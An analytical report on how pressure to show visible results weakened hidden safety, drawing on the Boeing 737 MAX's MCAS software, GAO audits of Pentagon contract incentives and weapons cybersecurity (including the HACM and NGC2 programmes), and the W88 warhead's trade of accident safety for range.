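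To keep attention on the schedule, managers had a conference-room clock counting down to the first time the aircraft drew power in the factory and to its first flight. After the first flight, in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to schedule. The programme also made or considered cuts that would not have shown on the day of the first flight. In 2012 it saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that a change to the aircraft's electronics has not broken something that used to work. Managers also considered cutting 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator.

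### What MCAS did

The 737 dates from 1967 and sits close to the ground. The MAX's new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to push the nose up further. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots also felt the control column slacken where FAA rules require a smooth change in force. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

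The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. If the angle passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, the flight computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This happened automatically, and no light or message alerted the pilot.

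If the pilot moved the stabiliser back with the switches on the control column, the software reset, and seconds later it moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a high angle. In a real approach to a stall this made sense, because each movement would lower the angle until the software stopped. But if a broken sensor was stuck on a high reading, the cycle would repeat however the aircraft moved. To stop it, pilots had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself and flip two switches that cut its electric power.

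### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

In the original design, MCAS could act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were unusually high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, where the FAA required acceptable handling for certification. On 30 March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The redesign also dropped the G-force condition, since a slow stall involves no unusual G-force, so a single false angle-of-attack reading could now trigger MCAS.

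Raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made repeated activation much more dangerous. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree push, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five activations, the same as after one uncorrected push. Under the old limit, the same effort would have cancelled every push completely.

The redesign therefore fixed a safety fault that certification flights would have exposed, but it worsened another that would appear only when a sensor failed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change. Teal told committee staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

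### One sensor and a four-second assumption

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. These sensors are exposed, and jetways, ground equipment and birds damage them. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker it developed from its 767 airliner for the US Air Force. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

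Aviation engineers rate a failure by its effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and higher ratings require more backup. Under FAA guidance, no single component's failure should lead to a catastrophe. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in ordinary flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, so it did not have to use a second sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would notice the movement and counter it, typically in about four seconds.

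Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough to a false activation of MCAS. In November 2012, more than three years before the redesign that gave MCAS more power, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a flight simulator. He found the result "catastrophic" because he could no longer stop the aircraft from flying too fast. Engineers copied this finding into at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

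The design relied on pilots as the backup for the sensor, but Boeing had a commercial reason to tell them as little as possible.

### How the facts failed to reach pilots and the regulator

In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS. They warned in the minutes that presenting it as "a new function" could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing feature that also moved the stabiliser. Before settling on this plan, they checked it with a colleague whose job was to represent the FAA, and he agreed.

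That colleague's role comes from delegated certification, under which the FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

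The redesign that made MCAS more powerful was approved on 30 March 2016. Hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, their main source of information about it. An FAA official agreed that day without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer training, which it estimated would take about two hours, without simulator sessions. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training in 2017, Forkner opposed it and talked one of them out of it.

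Another defect affected a cockpit alert meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing reported to its supplier that the software had tied this alert to an optional display, so the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell the airlines. The defect was not visible in normal flight, because a working alert also stays off when the sensors agree.

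The table traces how far each fact had travelled before the first crash.

| What people at Boeing knew | When | What the FAA had learned | What pilots had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to react | November 2012 | Nothing | Nothing |
| MCAS depended on one sensor | An engineer asked in December 2015 | Certification documents did not make it clear | Nothing |
| MCAS could act at low speed and move the tail 2.5 degrees | March 2016 | Boeing says it told the FAA repeatedly, but it did not update the certification plans | Nothing, since the manual no longer covered MCAS |
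| Repeated activation could pull the tail far out of position | June 2016 | Nothing from the representative who raised the concern | Nothing |
| The disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | August 2017 | Nothing | The manual described it as working |

Boeing disputes that it hid MCAS. Its lawyer told the committee that employees had disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, and had expressly called it new. Boeing also pointed out that FAA staff saw the stronger version during certification flights. The committee accepts that the FAA received information about MCAS, including some that described it as new. Boeing had no legal duty to share the ten-second result, and it confirmed that it found no record of sharing it.

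### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the plane's next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

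Within days Boeing and the FAA each sent pilots an advisory that did not name MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft of its advisory but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A year later the FAA's head of aviation safety told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

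The aircraft had no known technical faults when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, but soon after take-off its left sensor began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Boeing later changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator training for pilots.

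### The investigations and the courts

The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could easily see what it meant. If FAA engineers had known the details, the agency would probably have required an issue paper, a formal examination of an unusual design question. FAA files contained 88 issue papers on the MAX but none specifically on MCAS. The panel thought that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

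The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority (Insurance Journal, 2019). In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. The committee also discovered an unfinished FAA review of MCAS from February 2019, which had found no breach of regulations. The staff concluded that the regulatory system was at fault, because an aircraft that complied with its rules had crashed twice.

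The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud the following year. According to *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025), a post on a Spanish blog, a judge dropped the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, although he disagreed with it.

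Juries were still hearing families' claims for damages in 2026. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* previewed a third trial in Illinois over the Ethiopian crash, and Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reported an award to the family of a United Nations engineer.

### A rival, concealment, delegation or error?

The visible side of the MAX held up. The FAA certified it with the training Boeing wanted, and by then Boeing had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers. It became Boeing's fastest-selling aircraft and carried passengers for 17 months before the first fatal crash. There is one sign that ordinary quality was slipping too. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, warned managers that production pressure was harming quality, and wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing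 aircraft. But his warning came two years after the MCAS redesign, when Boeing was raising output to meet its orders, so the factory's problems do not explain the flaw in the software.

Competition from Airbus clearly influenced Boeing's early decisions. Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft within months of losing its exclusive hold on American Airlines, and putting new engines on the old airframe created the handling problem that MCAS was meant to solve. Airbus's influence after that is harder to isolate. Airlines would have wanted to avoid simulator training even without Airbus, though being able to buy from Airbus gave them more power to insist.

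Boeing's larger 787 had similar problems. Regulators grounded it in January 2013 after battery fires, and accident investigators later found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight. Employees told the committee that financial targets had gradually displaced engineering judgement since Boeing merged with the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends, together about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft, so it could have afforded more safety analysis. The evidence that pressure for visible results weakened hidden safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that the pressure came mainly from a rival.

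Concealment explains why pilots and regulators knew so little, but not why Boeing's engineers left MCAS dependent on one sensor. The mid-2013 minutes also record cost and training as the motive for playing MCAS down, so concealment was one of the ways commercial pressure did damage. Concealment also complicates the claim because Boeing's tests found these faults, even though tests are poor at finding rare ones. They appeared in the simulator in 2012 and again in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a test pilot's attempts to adjust the tail. The hazard stayed hidden from everybody else because Boeing did not pass on the results. A duty to report them would have helped more than further testing.

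Delegated certification made outsiders less likely to notice hidden hazards, but it cannot have been the only problem, because the FAA also accepted a rare-event hazard that its own engineers understood. If an engine broke apart, fragments could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. The FAA had warned in 1997 that putting new engines on the 737 would require reassessing this risk. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's design, but FAA managers accepted it. Inspectors who can see a hidden hazard are therefore useful only if someone with authority acts on their advice.

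Engineering error is the strongest competing explanation. Teal didn't know how the system he approved worked. When an engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing's pilots and technical experts discussed repeated activation and, as far as anyone can tell, sincerely judged that crews would cope.

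By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, whereas it would have owed Southwest at most $400 million. Risking the larger sum to save the smaller would have made financial sense only if the chance of disaster was below about 2%. This comparison leaves out the sales that Boeing might have lost to Airbus, but it also suggests that managers did not see the danger, rather than that they knowingly accepted it.

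Ignorance of better designs is a poor explanation, though, because Boeing had already built the safeguards that the MAX lacked into the tanker's MCAS. The tanker is not a clean comparison, since Boeing had also faced competition for that order, from Airbus's parent company. Boeing also did not do a fresh failure analysis after the MAX redesign, the step most likely to have revealed the mistake. Most plausibly, engineers made ordinary mistakes, and the programme's emphasis on keeping to schedule and avoiding new training gave people little reason to look for them.

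## Defence contracts that pay for milestones, and the weak cybersecurity of US weapons

Boeing gave the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX stock options for keeping to schedule. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) writes similar rewards into its contracts, so a weapons supplier's profit depends partly on what officials choose to measure. Cybersecurity is a good hidden property to study in these contracts because a weapon with weak security works normally until somebody attacks it, and Pentagon testers do attack the weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has published much of what they found.

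### What each kind of payment rewards

Under a contract with milestone payments, the supplier is paid after a dated, checkable event, such as a design review or a first flight. Officials can confirm that an aircraft flew more easily than they can find out which tests the supplier put off to fly it on time.

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum for a specified product, whatever the work costs. Because the supplier keeps what it saves, it has a strong reason to be efficient and an equally strong reason to skimp on anything the specification leaves out, such as hardware that makes a captured weapon harder to copy.

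Other contracts repay the supplier's costs and add a fee, which may be fixed. An incentive fee follows a formula, usually based on cost, though it can also reward timely delivery or technical results such as missile range. An award fee depends on officials' subjective judgement and, as SpaceNews explained, gives the official who sets it more power than most other contract types do. Award fees could therefore pay for hidden safety directly, because officials could reward a thorough failure analysis even if nobody can quantify its value.

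Some programmes also face time limits, which reward speed. The middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, gives a programme five years to develop a prototype or field a system. The Pentagon's newer metrics for deploying AI also reward speed.

| Reward or limit | What officials can check | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone payment | Whether the event happened on time | Tests and analyses that the supplier postponed |
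| Fixed price | Whether the product meets the specification | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Incentive fee | Cost, delivery date, range, speed | Qualities for which nobody agreed a number |
| Award fee | Whatever the officials decide to look at | Faults that nobody brings to them |
| Five-year limit | Whether a prototype exists in time | How few conditions the tests covered |

### Award fees paid whatever the outcome

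GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) compared fees with results in a random sample of 93 contracts, drawn from the 597 large ones with award or incentive fees that were active between 1999 and 2003, and drew on interviews with the officials in charge. It estimated that the median contract with an award fee had paid 90% of the fee available so far, and that award fees totalled about $8 billion. Officials often paid most of the fee whether a project fell far short of expectations, met them or exceeded them. On about half of the award-fee contracts, they also gave suppliers a second chance to earn fees they had missed the first time.

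Government Executive (2006) listed four programmes from the sample that were missing their goals: the Comanche helicopter, the F-22 and Joint Strike Fighter aircraft, and a network of infrared satellites. Their contractors had still received most of the fees available, and the four programmes accounted for 46% of the incentive money in the sample.

Part of the explanation is what officials graded. They often judged how well managers responded to feedback, how good their proposals were and whether data arrived punctually, instead of whether a weapon worked, on time and within budget. Officials therefore rewarded what they saw of a supplier from day to day, with a fee they could have used to reward hidden work. The Pentagon replied that paying part of the fee for satisfactory work was fair, but agreed that most of it should go to excellent work.

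The finding weakens one version of the claim, that suppliers neglect hidden safety to earn fees. A supplier that expects to collect about 90% of a fee whatever happens has little reason to do so. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this corresponds to a bonus rate close to zero. Fee formulas did not work reliably either. About half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts that the auditors reviewed missed or were likely to miss their target price.

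GAO recommended tying award fees to outcomes, and praised the Airborne Laser programme for paying when the supplier successfully demonstrated the system. Tying fees to outcomes would probably waste less money, but in the multitask model a large fee for a demonstration also draws effort away from hidden work.

### Testers who took control in a day

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is based partly on reports of security tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. It also uses interviews with the testing organisations, the National Security Agency and officials from nine weapons programmes, chosen to cover every service and to include highly connected weapons.

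Nearly every major weapon that went through operational testing in those years had security flaws that could have kept it from carrying out its mission. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up on the internet. One team displayed a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

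Operators often failed to notice the test teams' attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another system detected the intrusion, but its warning light was always red, so its operators had learned to ignore it. In a third test, the team rebooted the weapon's system, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. This last case fits poorly with the claim that hidden safety erodes before visible reliability, because it suggests that this system's visible reliability was poor too.

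Many programme officials nevertheless told the auditors that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security assessment. They pointed to lists of protections they had installed, but installing a protection does not guarantee that it works. In one system that restricted what each user could do, an ordinary user could read the administrator's password because internal messages were not encrypted.

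Some officials dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the testers had received more information about the system than an enemy would have. The testers and the National Security Agency answered that real attackers have far more time. One team had only 41 hours with a system, but a determined enemy could spend months or years on it. For the same reason, one Pentagon test official fairly criticised the use of the nine-second password as evidence, since how fast a tester gets in is a poor measure of security when an enemy can take its time.

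The auditors did not name the weapons or give average figures, which makes it impossible to say how typical the worst examples were. The weapons were also still in development, so their makers had time to fix the flaws before soldiers used them. But in one programme, the makers had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had found, which officials blamed on contractor error.

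### Why nobody had asked for security

The history fits the multitask argument fairly closely. Officials judge a weapons programme against a few top-level requirements, called key performance parameters. Cybersecurity was not a required parameter for many of the weapons then in development, and officials did not consider it when they compared possible designs. Until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid security assessments, reasoning that they should not be graded against requirements they didn't have.

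The requirements that did exist made the hidden weakness worse. Computers and network links help a weapon find targets and share data, which improves the performance that buyers measure, but each link also gives attackers a way in. Because buyers asked for these connections, the weakness could grow without any supplier neglecting anything.

Much of the remaining weakness came from ignorance. Test officials told GAO that many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. Some programme officials thought their weapons were safe because they had no direct internet connection, though an attacker can also get in through a radio or radar receiver. Cybersecurity specialists were also scarce. A 2014 RAND study found that the best could earn more than $200,000 a year, well above the Pentagon's pay scale.

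Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined the contracts of five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. GAO could not fully assess the other two, one because its requirements were classified and the other because it covered only an early phase. Officials later added requirements to three contracts, but in two of those the additions only required the supplier to follow Pentagon policy. Suppliers said that phrases such as "be cyber resilient" did not tell them what to build.

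The same contracts covered other matters in great detail. One specified how much vibration the system had to withstand on jet aircraft and, separately, on propeller aircraft, and included rules on dust, sand and fungus. Another set the required fuel efficiency and the terrain and speed for testing it. Pentagon guidance for programme managers includes the warning "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." But the auditors found no statement in any of the five contracts, when they were signed, of how officials would check that the system was secure.

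The difference arises partly because security is harder to measure than fuel efficiency, not simply because of negligence. A vehicle that reaches 55 miles per hour when the contract calls for 60 has failed, but nobody has an equally simple measure of how hard a radar is to hack. One programme office tried to write security requirements in terms of results but could not agree on them with its contractor. Contracts therefore tend to list protections, which officials can tick off even if the protections don't work.

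### Security testing in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon responded from 2014 by issuing or revising at least 15 policies and guides on weapons security. By 2021, all five programmes the auditors examined had run or planned security assessments, and one had changed its design as a result.

Progress has since been uneven. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), auditors asked 19 programmes on the rapid route whether they had done, or planned to do, key security assessments before moving to the next stage, as Pentagon guidance then recommended. Four said yes, compared with three of 12 the year before. The number of larger, slower programmes that did their assessments before key events fell. Several programmes planned to test later, which leaves less time to change the design.

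The rapid route cannot be the whole explanation, because the slower programmes were also falling behind. Staff losses may have contributed. Forty of 48 programmes reported trouble with staffing, and one lost 38% of its core team in a year. Some programmes did well. The Army developed its long-range hypersonic missile system on the rapid route, and a security exercise in 2025 found none of the vulnerabilities from the 2020 exercise.

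### HACM: five test flights instead of seven

The Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) is an Air Force missile that fighter aircraft will carry and that is meant to fly at least five times the speed of sound. Raytheon won a $985 million contract in 2022 to develop it under the five-year limit, according to DefenseScoop. Finalising the design took longer than expected, and the Air Force cut the planned flight tests from seven to five. Officials told GAO that five would still give them enough confidence to declare the missile operational (DefenseScoop, 2025).

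If all five flights succeed, the Air Force can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 45%. Seven successes would lower that limit to 35%. A fault that ruins one flight in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five flights and a 48% chance of not appearing in seven. Neither programme has enough flights to reveal a rare fault by counting failures, so losing two flights makes little statistical difference. The loss matters more because each flight lets engineers try different conditions and collect measurements that a ground test cannot provide.

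Other shortcuts may matter as much. Officials told GAO for its 2026 assessment that the HACM schedule had effectively no margin left. To protect the date of the first flight, the programme postponed work not needed for it and tested parts while engineers were still finishing the design. If a flight fails badly, there probably won't be time for all five. The Air Force also plans to start buying missiles for operational use before tests have demonstrated everything HACM is supposed to do.

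This is a good example of a deadline squeezing testing, but it only partly supports the claim. Flight tests check whether the missile does its ordinary job, so cutting them also leaves the Air Force knowing less about visible reliability. If the claim were right, cybersecurity should suffer first, but it seems to have held up. The programme has had an approved security strategy since April 2024, and its tests so far have not required any design changes.

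Raytheon's contract also repays its costs and adds a fixed fee. Economists recommend this kind of weak incentive when quality is hard to measure, but it did not keep the two flights from being dropped, because the pressure came from the schedule. Money may also have been a cause. Raytheon expected to go well over its cost baseline, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *One Hypersonic Missile's Delay May Explain Comeback of Another* reported that the Air Force had considered dropping the two tests to save money.

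### NGC2: a working prototype with open doors

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army system that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so that troops can see plans and data on wireless tablets. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced a prototype agreement with a team that included the data company Palantir and was led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Anduril boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. In a live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers used the system to fire 26 howitzer missions.

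On 5 September, seven weeks after the announcement, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo on its "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Any authorised user could reach all the data, nobody was logging what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access.

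The Army and its suppliers disputed what the memo meant, but not that it was real. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform (Reuters, in The Sunday Guardian). Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work (Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*). The memo was part of a wider review meant to find and fix such flaws (The Defense Post's *US Army Raises Security Concerns Over Next-Gen Command Platform Prototype*). In June 2026 the Army moved NGC2 from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril leading work on the shared data layer (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)).

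NGC2 fits the claim better than HACM does. The team had the visible function working within weeks, while basic protections such as activity logs were missing. But a prototype is expected to be incomplete, and a security official found the gaps before the Army fielded the system. If Garciga is right, the Army also fixed most of them far sooner than the programme that had corrected one of 20 flaws. However, the evidence for the repairs comes from people with an interest in the system's success.

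### Weapons whose visible performance also failed

Two other programmes are hard to reconcile with the claim that hidden safety erodes first. The Army used the rapid route for a headset that projects maps and sensor images in front of soldiers' eyes. Soldiers found it difficult to wear, and it performed no better than the equipment they already had. The Army skipped operational testing of the second version. It now has almost 10,000 headsets in storage that it will never field.

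Boeing developed the KC-46 tanker under a fixed-price contract. Its version of MCAS was safer than the 737 MAX's, with good hidden protection against a failed sensor, but the contract did not prevent a visible fault in the camera system that operators use to guide the boom on every refuelling flight. The cameras gave such poor depth perception that operators could scratch the stealth aircraft they were refuelling. By January 2026 Boeing had delivered 101 tankers and was still working on a replacement camera system.

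These cases suggest another way the same pattern can arise. Soldiers quickly noticed that the headset was no use, and the Army withdrew it. Tanker crews could see the camera's faults, so the Air Force knew it had to replace the camera. But users don't notice when a message is unencrypted. Even if hurried suppliers make as many visible mistakes as hidden ones, buyers will catch more of the visible ones, so most of the faults left in weapons that reach service will be hidden.

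### The case for milestones

Delay also endangers troops, because a weapon still in development can't protect them. Major US weapons now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) warned that delays put troops at risk of receiving weapons that don't meet their needs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) described waste in this system as a loss of billions of dollars, well beyond occasional overpriced parts. If officials pay only for events they can check, they can stop paying a supplier that isn't delivering.

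Demonstrations also protect buyers from suppliers' optimism. The programme office for one Army air-defence missile judged some critical technologies to be less mature than the contractors had reported, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*, though nobody could say for certain why. Without test results, officials would have had to rely on the contractors' assessment.

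Speed and care also don't always conflict. Of 40 programmes that entered the rapid route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. The auditors recommend starting with proven technology and testing early versions with the soldiers who will use them, which should reveal problems sooner. The Pentagon could also make hidden safety a milestone, for example by releasing money only after a team of hackers has failed to break in. The objection is therefore mainly to the Pentagon's choice of milestones.

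### How far rivalry is to blame

The Pentagon's stated reason for hurrying is competition with adversaries, and its November 2025 acquisition strategy aims to field technology faster than they do. Suppliers also compete. Three days before Chiulli signed the NGC2 memo, the Army announced another competitive award for prototypes (U.S. Army, *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025).

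But neither fact shows that rivalry caused the weak security. GAO and others had warned about it for decades, and many of the weapons that testers broke into between 2012 and 2017 probably began development when Washington worried less about China. As that worry grew, the Pentagon tested its weapons' security more, at least until recently. Ignorance, a shortage of specialists and the lack of a simple measure for security would each have produced similar weapons without a rival.

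The Pentagon has the test reports needed to compare security flaws in weapons developed in a hurry and those that were not. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because the published accounts do not identify the weapons that testers broke into.

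## The W88 warhead: accident safety traded for range

Officials knew about the main weakness of the US Navy's W88 nuclear warhead before anyone built one. In 1983 they chose greater range and firepower over a safer explosive. The rival was the Soviet Union, so this case tests the claim for competition between states. The Trident II (D5), a submarine-launched missile, carries the W88. Trident II missiles carry more than two-thirds of deployed US nuclear warheads, according to Wolfe's (2026) testimony for the Navy to a House subcommittee.

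### Two explosives and two rocket fuels

In a nuclear warhead, chemical explosive surrounds a hollow shell of plutonium, called the pit, and crushes it until a chain reaction begins. If an accident sets off the explosive, safeguards should prevent a nuclear blast, but the explosion can still turn the plutonium into dust fine enough to inhale. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, estimated that such an explosion in one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre if the explosive only burned.

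The panel compared conventional high explosive, which can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, with insensitive high explosive, which needs an impact at 1,200 to 1,300 miles per hour. Insensitive high explosive would probably survive a plane crash without detonating, but it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so designers must make the warhead bigger and heavier or accept a weaker one.

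Missile designers face a similar choice between solid propellants. Class 1.1 and class 1.3 propellants catch fire about equally easily, but a tiny explosive charge can make class 1.1 detonate, while class 1.3 needs a charge of more than 350 ounces (about ten kilograms), if it detonates at all. But class 1.1 gives about 4% more thrust for the same rate of burning.

The Trident II uses class 1.1 propellant in all three stages. Its designers also placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor, instead of on top of it, to fit the stages into a submarine's launch tube. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it and the motor detonated, fragments could hit the sides of the warheads. US warheads must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a significant nuclear yield if their explosive detonates at any single point. The panel could not rule out a nuclear yield if fragments struck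 several points at once.

### What safety would have cost the Navy

The Navy wanted a missile that could destroy Soviet missile silos and underground command centres from submarines far from Soviet territory. According to Stanford University News Service, the missile needed heavier warheads and a range of at least 4,100 nautical miles, but it had to fit in a launch tube whose size was already fixed.

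The panel described three ways the Navy could have used insensitive explosive, each with a different loss of performance. It also estimated the cost of a safer third stage. The Congressional Budget Office's *Rethinking the Trident Force* (1993) gave the Navy's cost estimate for changing all three stages.

| Safer choice | Cost in performance |
|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive, with full range and eight warheads | Modestly lower explosive yield |
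| Insensitive explosive, with full yield and eight warheads | About 10% less range |
| Insensitive explosive, with full yield and range | Seven warheads instead of eight |
| Class 1.3 propellant in the third stage | 100 to 150 nautical miles, under 4% of range |
| Class 1.3 propellant in all three stages | 500 to 750 nautical miles |

The officials who chose the conventional explosive said that the missile's maximum range with all eight warheads had great strategic importance, and that insensitive explosive would add almost nothing to safety because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases and then took them to sea. That same year, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, agreed that new weapons should use insensitive explosive unless design or operational needs required the smaller, more energetic kind, an exception that covered the W88.

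The Navy got the performance it wanted. In the Budget Office's comparison, the Trident II with W88 warheads was the only submarine-launched weapon that could destroy the most heavily protected targets.

### Why flight tests could not show the loss

The Navy planned to buy 628 missiles and fire 190 of them in tests, according to *Rethinking the Trident Force*. But a loading accident happens before launch, so its likelihood can't be estimated from successful flights, however many there are. The flights measure range and accuracy, which the riskier explosive and propellant improved.

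The sensitivity of each explosive was known, since laboratories can measure it cheaply, but nobody could measure the chance that an accident would detonate the motor and that the motor would then detonate the warheads. The panel wanted more data before anyone could say credibly whether the missile and warhead met modern safety standards. It also thought that confirming by measurement a risk as low as one in a million was physically impossible. By the rule of three, that would take about three million staged accidents without a detonation.

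Calculation can partly replace such trials, but it can also mislead. Until the late 1980s, weapon designers simulated accidental explosions in two dimensions. Faster computers then allowed three-dimensional simulations, which showed that some warheads in the stockpile were more likely to produce an unintended nuclear explosion than designers had believed. The public version of the report does not name those warheads. Von Hippel, in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, inferred from an earlier assessment by the weapons physicist Ray Kidder that the problem lay in nuclear artillery shells, so this finding should not count as evidence against the W88.

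### The Drell panel and the decision not to refit

The panel found that Cold War programmes had put yield, payload and range ahead of safety. Serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after people knew of them. At the start of 1990, only a quarter of the US stockpile had insensitive explosive. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members usually reported to that service. The panel therefore proposed independent "red teams" to look for dangers that designers had missed, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who claimed a weapon was safe.

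The plant that made the W88's pits had shut down, and the panel asked the government to decide quickly whether to use the pause to design a safer Trident II missile and warhead. The panel did not itself recommend a redesign.

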